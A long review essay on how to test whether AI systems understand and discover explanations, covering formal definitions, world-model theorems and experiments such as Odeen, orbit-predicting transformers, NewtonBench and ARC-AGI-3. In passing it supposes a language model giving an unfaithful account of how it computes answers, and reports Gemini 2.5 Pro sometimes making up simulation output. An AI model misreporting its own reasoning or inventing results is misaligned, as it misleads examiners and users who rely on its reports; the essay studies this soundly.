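Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out because they are rare. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest choosing RID so that an agent at the limit has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, which makes RID about 0.0005. If an agent gives a ridiculous answer with probability r, its chance of giving none in n questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that r is below 0.0005, the examiner would have to see nearly 6,000 answers in a row without a ridiculous one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule of thumb is to use 1,000 questions to test the average score and 10,000 to test for ridiculous answers. If a person has to judge each answer at a cost of $10, the larger test costs $100,000, and the examiner must pay again each time the developer retrains the model.

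They argue that explanations can greatly reduce the number of questions the test needs: "an explanation is worth a thousand questions". Suppose half of the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent explains the procedure it uses to multiply. The examiner can work out how the procedure scores on every multiplication question without asking any of them. Only the literature score remains uncertain, and since literature is half the domain, an error of 0.10 in that score changes the overall score by 0.05. The examiner therefore needs about 185 literature questions instead of 738 mixed ones. The number of questions needed to test for ridiculous answers falls less, by about half.

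This saving depends on two assumptions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham state explicitly. The first is that the self-explanation is faithful, meaning that the agent used the procedure it gave. The second is that the agent reliably uses that procedure on all the other questions it fits. A language model could describe long multiplication perfectly but compute its own products in some other way. The examiner would then learn how good long multiplication is without learning how good the model is. They could check by asking some multiplication questions, but this would reduce the saving.

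Leyton-Brown and Shoham are pragmatists about understanding, and hold that looking inside an agent adds no evidence beyond its answers. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about explanations. An agent that follows its stated procedure and one that only recites it may give the same answers to the questions they are asked, but it is safe to skip the remaining questions only for the first agent.

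They do insist on an unambiguous procedure, such as a program or an equation, because fluent text is not enough. In November 2023 they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A started and ended before B ended. They then asked whether B or C started first, which those facts don't determine. ChatGPT explained step by step that the order was B, C, A. When they asked whether it was sure, it explained that the order was A, C, B. They concluded that the language models of the time understood only very narrow domains, such as the capital cities of countries. Anyone can apply the same definition to a later model.

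Whether the definition captures explanatory understanding depends on the choice of questions. If every question gives the length of a shadow and asks for the height of the pole, an agent can answer them all correctly with an equation that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also count a lookup in a company's database as an explanation of the answer that John works there, although the lookup shows how the agent knows this, not why John took the job. To test explanatory understanding, the examiner has to fill Q with what-if questions. Even then, a test of 738 random questions supports conclusions only about questions from the same distribution, not about stranger cases that users may raise later.

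### Explanation relative to a listener

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines explanation in terms of causes and what the listener already knows. It describes the world with a structural model, a set of variables with an equation for each variable whose value the model determines. The equations run only from cause to effect, so a flagpole's height can explain the length of its shadow, but not the reverse.

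Suppose a forest has burned down, and either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start the fire. (Halpern and Pearl's own example has two arsonists.) Write L = 1 if lightning struck, M = 1 if someone dropped a match and F = 1 if the forest burned, so that the equation for the fire is F = L or M. A listener who knows only that the forest burned has to consider three situations possible: lightning alone, a match alone, or both. Call this set K. A statement X = x explains a fact φ relative to K if it meets four conditions:

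- EX1: φ is true in every situation in K. The listener already accepts that the forest burned.
- EX2: in every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of φ.
- EX3: X = x has no unnecessary parts, so no part of it would satisfy EX2 alone.
- EX4: X = x is true in some situation in K and false in another, so the listener considers it possible but does not know it.

"Someone dropped a match" meets all four conditions. The case with both lightning and a match is harder, because the forest would have burned without the match. Halpern and Pearl handle this by letting other variables take values they did not actually have. Without the lightning, the forest burns only if the match is dropped, so the match counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, lightning is also an explanation.

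What counts as an explanation depends on what the listener knows and on the model. The match fails EX4 for a listener who already knows about it. Suppose instead that the forest was damp, so that a fire could start either from lightning and a match together or from an unattended campfire. Then the match alone isn't an explanation, because for all the listener knows, someone dropped a match, no lightning struck and the campfire burned the forest. "A match and lightning" is an explanation, and so is "a campfire".

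Halpern and Pearl also define partial explanations. For example, somebody explains Victoria's tan by saying that she went to the Canary Islands. This explanation fails EX2, because it may have rained there and she may have got her tan at a salon. If the listener thinks it is 90 per cent likely that the islands were sunny, given that she went and came back tanned, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

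Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, keep EX1, drop the other three conditions and add a speaker to the model. When the speaker says "because X = x", the listener discards every situation in which X = x did not cause the fact, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, Bob can rule out the possibility that she was in Rome but it was not sunny, so he also learns about the weather. The speaker chooses her words by predicting what such a listener will conclude. This fits ordinary conversation better than calling Alice's answer only partial. But Bob has to trust that the "because" is true. If it is false, he discards the actual situation, and a speaker who predicts his conclusions well can use this to mislead him.

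Halpern and Pearl's basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true either. For the first listener, lightning explains the fire even if the sky was clear all week. They point out that one can add that requirement, and anyone judging a machine's explanations should add it. Otherwise the machine could pass by naming any sufficient cause the listener hasn't ruled out.

What counts as an explanation also depends on the structural model. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a television that sometimes shows no picture for unknown reasons even though its picture tube works. The missing picture has no full explanation in their model until they add a variable that names the mysterious cause. They say that people often create explanations by adding names like this, as when they introduce gods or name a cluster of symptoms. So by their definition, Demeter's grief can explain winter to a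 Greek whose model includes it. The general version of their definition allows an explanation to supply a missing piece of the model, such as the link between asbestos and lung cancer, but they have no condition that distinguishes a good model from a bad one. Deutsch tries to supply such a condition by requiring that an explanation be hard to vary.

### Justifying every step

A listener may be unable to understand a true explanation even if it meets all of Halpern and Pearl's conditions. *Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) defines understanding in justification logic, which represents an agent's reasons for its beliefs. The paper treats an explanation as a tree of statements that leads from premises to a claim. An agent understands the explanation if and only if it can justify every premise and every step.

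Suppose the explanation is that lightning struck a dry tree (A), so the tree caught fire (B), so the forest burned (C). If the agent has a justification t for A, a justification d for "if A then B" and a justification e for "if B then C", it can combine them into e·(d·t), which justifies C. If it can't justify A, it can only form e·(d·x), where x marks the gap. The agent understands the explanation exactly when the combined expression has no gaps.

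The explainer can tell from the gaps what to say next. Luo and colleagues prove that if the explainer knows of an explanation the listener understands, a conversation in which the listener reports back will end with the listener justified in believing the claim. They also assume that agents don't automatically combine what they know. Someone may be able to justify A and both steps but not connect them until they hear the explanation.

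But this definition is too easy to satisfy. Its steps are ordinary logical implications, so the flagpole is a problem again. A student who can justify the sun's angle, the shadow's length and the trigonometry would count as understanding the shadow's "explanation" of the height. The logic also leaves basic justifications unanalysed, so a teacher's word could justify every premise and every step. A student who relied on it would be like Hills's person who accepts a reason for giving to charity without seeing how it works.

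Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, published in June, asks for more. An earlier logic of Wei's required two explanations at different levels, one of the fact and another of why the first explains it. In Skow's litmus example, someone who knows only that the paper turned red because it went into acid has the first and lacks the second. The new logic allows any number of levels. Each explanation t has a grade gr(t), and agent i understands why φ at level n, written Uᵢⁿφ, if:

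- i knows that φ; and
- there is a single explanation t, with gr(t) ≥ n, that is available to i in every situation that i considers possible.

An agent's degree of understanding is the highest level it reaches. Agent i understands why φ better than agent j if i's degree is higher and j at least knows that φ. A child, a student and a researcher may all understand why the Earth orbits the Sun, each better than the one before. The child understands it better than someone who knows only that the Earth orbits the Sun.

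The word "single" matters because someone who thinks that either lightning or a match burned the forest may have a good explanation for each case but none that fits both. They can form the explanation "one or the other", but Wei gives it a lower grade than either part because it doesn't identify the cause. If both parts have grade 2, the combination has at most grade 1.

Wei also proves that a computer can decide whether any given formula of the logic is valid, if there is a maximum level and the rules for what counts as self-evident are simple enough. With unlimited levels, no proof system with only finite proofs can capture everything that follows from an infinite set of premises. The infinite set "i understands this better than j", "j reaches level 1", "j reaches level 2" and so on shows why. Any finite number of these statements can be true together, but they can't all be true, because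 j would then have ideal understanding and nobody could understand better.

None of this measures anyone's understanding. Wei lets users of the logic decide what earns an explanation a higher grade, which could be greater specificity, a better fit with the rest of science or holding up under more changes. The levels also form a single ranking, so if one agent's explanation is more specific and another's holds up under more changes, the logic can only place one above the other or call them equal, though it would often be more sensible to do neither.

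### What capable agents must have learned

A different line of work starts from what an agent can do, and proves that the agent must have learned a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works from which it can predict the results of actions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision and gets a payoff. They assume that:

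- the decision doesn't affect the facts on which the payoff depends, as a bet on whether it will rain doesn't affect the rain;
- the best decision depends on how those facts are likely to turn out; and
- the agent decides optimally after any of a large set of changes to the world, such as forcing a variable to take some value, and after any random mixture of these changes.

They prove that, for almost all such problems, the agent's decisions determine the full causal model of everything that influences the payoff, meaning which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases. For example, if a variable affects only how widely the payoff varies, and the agent cares only about the average, the agent's decisions reveal nothing about it.

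The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a forest will burn, and wins if it is right. The chance of fire is 0.2 if lightning strikes and 0.01 if it doesn't. The agent should bet against a fire in both cases, so its bets don't reveal whether it knows that lightning matters. An experimenter then tells the agent that somebody will burn the forest down with probability 1 − q, whether or not lightning strikes, and will otherwise leave it alone. If the natural chance of fire is p, the total chance is 1 − q + qp, which equals one half when q = 1/(2(1 − p)). As q rises, an optimal agent stops betting on a fire at q = 0.625 if lightning is certain to strike, and at about q = 0.505 if it is certain not to. The experimenter can calculate p in each case from where the agent switches, and the difference between the two values shows that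 lightning causes fires.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt extend the result to an agent whose average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most δ. The experimenter then recovers an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causes. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions after changes of this kind.

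Most agents affect the world they live in, which the first assumption excludes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, it has at least two actions, and the probabilities of what each action does never change. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, one can extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

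|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method gives the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, a robot will press a button 100 times and must commit at the start to one of two goals: that a valve opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it changes its choice when k is around 70, the valve must open on about 70 per cent of presses. Longer sequences give finer estimates, and the proof needs the agent to be competent at only n such goals.

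The error limit gets smaller as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an outcome with probability 0.5 is within about 0.075. For an accident with probability 0.001, the limit is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing useful about the accident. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that no useful limit exists for an agent that cares only about the very next state. Such an agent's choice shows which of two actions is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. Results about what successful agents must be like are sometimes called *selection theorems*. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work to robust decisions under uncertainty.

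The theorems are a good argument against the view that a system could be generally capable with only a collection of reflexes. But Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of the transition probabilities as a world model, and they prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains this information. This doesn't mean that some part of the agent represents these probabilities or uses them to plan. One can work out the length of the lunar day from a long enough tide table, though the table contains no model of the moon. In practice, no table could list a good action for every goal in a complicated world, so a real agent that met the theorems' conditions would have to calculate its choices somehow. The theorems hold for any design, so learning how it does this requires experiments and studies of the insides of networks.

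### Whether a world model is an explanation

A world model contains the answers to some of the what-if questions that Woodward expects an explanation to answer. The causal models of the 2024 theorem contain the most, since they include the effects of forcing each variable to a new value. The models of the 2025 theorem include only the effects of the agent's own actions. For example, the robot's model includes the fact that pressing the button opens the valve 70 per cent of the time. An engineer who asks why the valve sticks wants to know what would happen if it were less rusty, but the model doesn't include that information if rust isn't part of the state.

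The two theorems also don't require an agent's world model to be compact. A machine with 20 on-off switches has about a million states, so a table of the probability of moving from each state to every other has about a trillion entries for each action. Someone who knew how the switches were wired might be able to describe the machine in a page. Both descriptions would support the same predictions, but only the shorter one has the economy that Kitcher and Mitchell and Krakauer look for in an explanation.

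The agent also does not need to be able to state its model. In both proofs, an outside experimenter extracts the model by giving the agent carefully chosen problems and observing what it does. The agent could pass all of these tests and, like the chicken-sexer, be unable to explain its choices. For the same reason, a language model that explains a domain poorly may still have a model of it.

The most serious gap is that the theorems guarantee nothing about what an agent will do outside the range in which it is competent. Deutsch's ancient astronomer could amend the axial-tilt theory for the far south without contradicting any of his observations. An agent that planned its planting perfectly from Ethiopia to the Shetland Islands might have learned either the original theory or the amended one. Its choices there would be the same either way, so no experimenter could tell from them which theory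 it had learned, or what it would do in Australia. A more general agent leaves less room for this, because each new region in which it succeeds rules out some of the false theories. But neither theorem requires the agent's model to have reach, in Deutsch's sense, beyond the regions where the agent already succeeds.

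## Experiments on whether AI systems can discover explanations

Someone who builds an artificial world knows the true explanation of everything that happens in it. They can hide the explanation from an AI system, let the system observe or experiment, and then test it on cases where the true explanation and a false one give different answers. The experimenter can settle whether the system's explanation is true and whether the system had read it somewhere, which people can dispute when an AI system makes a discovery about the real world.

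### Guessing rules and rejecting them

In *Explanatory Learning*, Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022) tested a machine version of guessing and criticising, based on the accounts of science given by Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. In their puzzle game, Odeen, each row of coloured squares and pyramids either obeys or breaks a secret rule, such as "exactly one pyramid pointing up". A row has six places, each empty or holding one of six figures, so there are 7⁶ = 117,649 possible rows. There are about 25,000 possible rules. In each game the system sees 32 labelled rows, which are enough to rule out every rule but one, then labels 1,176 new rows. It succeeds if its labels are closer to those of the secret rule than to those of any other rule.

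Norelli and colleagues used a system of two neural networks. One takes labelled rows and proposes a rule, and the other takes a rule and a row and predicts whether the row obeys the rule. The system learns the language of the rules from scratch, using 1,438 solved games, each with its rule written as a string of symbols. In a new game, the first network proposes 300 rules and the second checks each one against the 32 labelled rows. The system keeps the rule that fits best and discards the rest, without adjusting any rule to improve its fit.

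This system found the right rule in 880 of 1,132 new games, or 77.7 per cent. A network of similar size that labelled rows directly, without proposing any rules, produced labels that matched the secret rule in 15.6 per cent of games. A version of it that also learned to write out the rule did so in 22.5 per cent. Yet these two direct networks labelled about 90 per cent of the new rows correctly, against 98 per cent for the system that guessed and checked. Testing only their predictions would have made them look nearly as good, though they had the wrong rule in more than three-quarters of the games. The second direct network wrote out the right rule in only 3.5 per cent of games, so in most of the games where its labels matched the secret rule, it wrote out a different one.

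The training games included rules with "at least two", "at most two" and "exactly one", but never "exactly two". The guessing system still found 40 per cent of the 72 test rules that contained "exactly two", while one direct network found 4 per cent and the other found none. The variety of training games also mattered more than the amount of data. The system found 40.2 per cent of the rules when trained on 1,438 solved games with 100 labelled rows each, but 35.4 per cent when trained on 500 games with 10,000 rows each, about 35 times as much data.

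The comparison is somewhat unfair to the direct networks, since they had one attempt at each game and the guessing system had 300. Odeen is also small enough that a computer could try all 25,000 rules, and the players know that one of them is right. The experiment supports Deutsch's view that a system does better when it proposes whole explanations and rejects the bad ones. It doesn't test whether a machine can think of an idea that its language has no words for, as people once had to do to explain the stars.

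### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very well. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also discovers Newton's law.

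They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded only the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

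To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from very little data. A physicist who knows the force on a planet at a few points of its orbit can fill in the rest, because she assumes that the force depends on the masses and the distance. Someone without that assumption would fill in the gaps differently. The test had three steps:

1. They invented 100 small tasks. In each, the answer was a simple function of the state of a solar system (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They retrained a copy of the network on 100 examples of each task and had it extend the pattern to new orbits. A network that relied on the state would give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar answers for orbits in very different states.
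2. They retrained the network to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces. Its predictions for the other 99 per cent were poor.
3. They retrained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Applied to the network's predictions in five different samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all.

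As a check, they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, and ran the same search on its predictions. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it can find the law if the predictions follow it. But this method started with the masses and distances, while the network had to work them out from the orbits, so the check doesn't show that the network's task was possible.

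Part of the task was impossible. The force on a small planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its acceleration is GM/r², where M is the mass of the star. The planet's own mass cancels out, so nobody can work it out from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues' design mostly gets round this. In the second step they rescaled the forces so that only the pattern along each orbit counted. In the third they gave the network two true values of the force for each test orbit, which should be enough to fix the unknown constant. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, each of which visibly pulls on the other, and again recovered a nonsensical law.

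A better objection is that the training never rewarded the network for learning Newton's law. The network only had to predict the next position, which it could do by fitting an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they retrained such a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but its wrong board had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. So training a network to predict can leave it without an explanation even when its predictions are nearly perfect. This doesn't contradict the theorems about world models, because they apply to agents that succeed at many different goals, and the orbit network had only one.

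In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a blurred map of space, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone 1/r². They built new networks that read the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and trained them with random noise in the past positions so that small errors would not grow.

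These networks predicted well but still did not find Newton's law. When a network could see the previous 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). When they let it see only two positions, this reversed, and they could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. The reason is that Newton's law gives the next position from the last two. For a short time step Δt, it is approximately

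r(next) = 2r(now) − r(before) − GM(Δt)² r(now)/|r(now)|³.

With two positions, the network has to calculate something like the last term, the acceleration due to gravity. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead. The network that did so predicted the distant future better, so improving prediction led away from the deeper theory.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simple design choices determine whether a network becomes a curve-fitter or a physicist. I would give the network less credit. They restricted the network to two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two, which is already a large part of Newton's idea. All the stars in their simulation had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They found the force inside the network because they were looking for it, and they acknowledge that the network doesn't output an equation.

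Large language models might do better than small networks trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of mid-2025. Each model received the 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of the results were poor, and the formulas recovered from them were wrong. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the test measured whether they could recognise a known explanation in unfamiliar numbers. It covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

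### Laws and rules that the training text does not contain

To test whether a language model can discover a law, experimenters have to use a law it can't have read. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues published in 2026, does this by altering known laws. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). An agent, here a language model that can run experiments, might choose two masses and a distance and receive the force between them. If the altered law made gravity fall off with the cube of the distance, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The agent has to recover the equation itself, not just predict the measurements. The tasks get harder as the equations become more complicated and the systems surrounding the hidden law become larger.

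Yu, Feng and colleagues report the newest scores in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026). They tested three models, first as plain agents and then with EpiCompass, software that keeps a tree of hypotheses and records which observations support or contradict each one.

| Model | Plain agent, all tasks | Plain agent, easiest tasks | Plain agent, hardest tasks | With EpiCompass, all tasks | With EpiCompass, hardest tasks |
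|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 86.1% | 3.7% | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 78.7% | 7.4% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 94.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 16.7% |

All three models are smaller than their developers' flagships, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. They do show that these models can recover simple laws they have never read, which is more than Chomsky and his colleagues expected of programs that only describe and predict.

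The task is still narrower than most science. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent already knows which variables are relevant, so it never has to consider whether something it can't see is affecting the results. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less of this help. They experiment in simulated worlds with strange physics, see only the raw paths of moving particles, and must submit both a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. In May 2026, the strongest of eleven frontier models passed only half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure.

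Yu and colleagues also used these worlds, and in one of their results an agent became much better at predicting the worlds but no better at explaining them. With EpiCompass, the error in Gemini-3.7-Flash's predicted paths fell tenfold, from 0.121 to 0.012, while the score for its written explanations fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506. The other two models' explanation scores rose slightly, from 0.300 to 0.379 and from 0.409 to 0.424, while their prediction errors fell by far more.

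*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes 14 scenes that each change one physical law, along with an ordinary room containing three balls and a grey tile that has no physical effect. The ordinary room is a useful addition because any new law an agent reports there is made up.

An experimenter could also keep the real laws of physics but train a language model only on text from before a known discovery. A model trained on nothing written after 1904 could not have copied special relativity from Einstein's 1905 paper. But its training text could include Lorentz's equations and Poincaré's statement of the principle of relativity, so judges would have to decide how much was left to discover. The experimenter would also have to remove later footnotes and misdated documents, and avoid questions that contain most of the answer, such as "What follows if light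 has the same speed for every observer?" A success would be impressive, but a model might fail only because there is too little old text to train it well.

In all of these tests the agent knows what kind of thing it is looking for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests for AI, published ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test whether agents can manage without that knowledge. It consists of small games without instructions. A player has to try moves to find out what each one does, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all of the games. The best AI system scored 0.50 per cent at the launch. The foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent by late July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

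The foundation published another score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 99.9 per cent. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model receives about its earlier moves. The 62.7 per cent is from the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, while the 99.9 per cent is from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. Part of the increase from 0.50 per cent in March to 99.9 per cent therefore came from the software rather than the model. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that the remaining failures on the standard one came more often from losing track of what had happened earlier than from failing to work out the rules.

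In either case the score depends only on how well the agent plays, and an agent can win by using a rule that it never states, as with the robots and buttons of the world-model theorems. But a system that wins unfamiliar games nearly every time must have learned a lot about what its actions do. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is also a good reason not to treat the low scores of smaller models elsewhere as a limit.

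### Whether AI scientists change their minds

An agent can reach the right answer after ignoring half of its evidence, so in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach their answers. They ran more than 25,000 trials in eight scientific domains, with three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) in two kinds of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Some tasks mostly required following a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution by running chemical tests on a limited sample.

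They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' written records as forming a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, updating a belief and so on, and mark which steps drew on which. The records didn't look much like good science:

- In 68 per cent of them, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it.
- In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. This rose to 63 per cent in the domains that depend on hypotheses.
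- In 71 per cent, it never updated a belief.
- In only 26 per cent did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it.
- In 7 per cent, it brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis.

The agents reasoned in much the same way whether they were following a procedure or investigating something unknown. In the harder domains, seeing the first steps of a successful attempt did not help them, and they improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. In two of the domains, an agent had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts.

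These percentages are easy to misread because they count records in which something happened at least once. An agent that used 19 results and ignored one would still be among the 68 per cent. A record may also show no revision because the agent's first hypothesis was correct, because the agent was following a procedure and had no real hypothesis, or because it changed its mind without writing that down. One of the three models labelled all the records, including its own. Yu and colleagues used a stricter definition with another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench, counting only cases in which an agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis and kept the hypothesis anyway. This happened in 15.7 per cent of attempts, which would still be high for a scientist but is far below 71 per cent.

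If agents don't revise their beliefs unprompted, software can make them track those beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes a protocol for this. An agent must register each hypothesis with a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare the hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In the experiment, an agent investigated which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so the experiment shows how the agent worked but can't fully show whether it was right.

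An ordinary planning agent with the same base model, GPT-5.5, spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent usually changed its beliefs after new evidence. For example, it proposed an electronic explanation for the order of atoms in one family of crystals with a confidence of 0.50, and lowered this to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and lowered that to 0.18. Anyone can read this history in the register, which helps a supervisor.

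But the zero for the planning agent is less striking given that Takahara and Mizoguchi made only three runs for each condition, and only the agent with the protocol had a place to write down its beliefs. The numbers also come from the agent itself. No hypothesis that it first rated above 0.7 ended below 0.5, which, they say, could mean either that the agent's confident guesses were good or that it didn't test them hard enough. The best evidence for its final rules is that they correctly predicted the preferred structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

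Yu and colleagues' results on NewtonBench are better evidence that keeping track of beliefs improves the conclusions, because the right answers there are known. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the explained differences in success, against 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. But they compared two ordinary scaffolds, neither of which was built to track beliefs, so their finding doesn't rule out that other scaffolds could help.

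The most favourable result is from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026), which compared language models with Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to adjust the probabilities of hypotheses. Suppose a protein is equally likely to be of type A or type B, and a test comes out positive for 80 per cent of type A and 20 per cent of type B. After one positive result, the probability of type A should be 0.8. After two, it should be 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The paper's tasks had eight invented types of protein and six experiments, with more complicated probabilities.

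Models that answered without a chain of thought ended up giving the true type at least 30 percentage points less probability than an agent that updated exactly and chose its own experiments. Newer models that used a chain of thought came very close to the exact answer, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, matched the exact agent throughout. In a version too complicated to solve by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a computer simulation, but it could not run one and sometimes made up the output. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent again.

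I don't think this conflicts with the April study. Filbry and colleagues gave the models a list of hypotheses, the probability of each result under each hypothesis, and an instruction to update. The April agents had to notice for themselves that a result mattered, decide which hypothesis it bore on, and stop to reconsider. A model can update correctly when told to and still fail to do so unprompted. The two studies also tested different models, so some of the gap may be progress. Running the same models on both kinds of task would show how much.

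Filbry and colleagues' other test is a little closer to real research because the models had to come up with both the questions and the candidate animals in a game of twenty questions. Reasoning helped in this test too, and the best model's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the candidates were familiar animals, and the models had to be consistent only with their own judgements of how likely each answer was.

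Deutsch objected that Bayesian updating can only choose among hypotheses that someone has already thought of, and the evidence so far fits this. When Yu and colleagues added EpiCompass to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, the agent held on to a hypothesis despite conflicting evidence in 9.5 per cent of attempts, down from 15.7 per cent. It considered too narrow a range of hypotheses, or failed to follow up a promising one, in 14.8 per cent of attempts, a smaller drop from 16.9 per cent.

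## Tests of whether AI systems understand explanations they are given

A system that cannot create an explanation may still understand one it is given. An examiner can test this by checking whether the system can apply the explanation to a case it hasn't seen.

### Three levels of question

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test of understanding for both people and machines. It treats understanding as an ability, so an examiner can judge it from the agent's answers alone. The examiner asks factual questions, questions that call for an explanation, and Woodward's questions about what would happen if things were different. An agent can look up the answer to a factual question, but to answer a what-if question it needs a good explanation and some knowledge of where that explanation stops applying.

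Suppose the phenomenon is a half-kilogram weight bouncing on a hanging spring with a stiffness k of 50 newtons per metre. The time for one full bounce, called the period, is T = 2π√(m/k), or about 0.63 seconds. The examiner could ask:

1. What is the period? This takes a formula and one line of arithmetic.
2. Why does a heavier weight bounce more slowly rather than faster? At a given distance from its resting point, a heavy weight and a light one feel the same force back towards that point, and the same force accelerates the heavy one less.
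3. What would happen if the spring were four times as stiff, if we took it to the Moon, or if it broke? The stiffer spring would halve the period. On the Moon the weight would stretch the spring by 1.6 centimetres instead of 9.8, but the period would stay the same. If the spring broke, the weight would fall and the formula would no longer apply.

The examples of the stiffer spring and the broken spring are adapted from Barman and colleagues. Stiffness is a variable already in the model, while the break is a change from outside it, so an agent that knows only the formula can handle the first but not the second. In the proposed test, an agent's score would be a weighted count of its correct answers. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. The paper gives no scores for any system.

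A reviewer objected that the what-if questions alone would be enough. Barman and colleagues replied that an agent which can answer some "why" questions but no what-if questions still has a little understanding, which the examiner should record. They also think that any agent able to answer what-if questions should be able to answer "why" questions. That is doubtful, because a network fitted to a million measurements of springs could give the period for any weight and stiffness without having any account of why the period changes. This possibility is a better reason than theirs to keep the levels separate.

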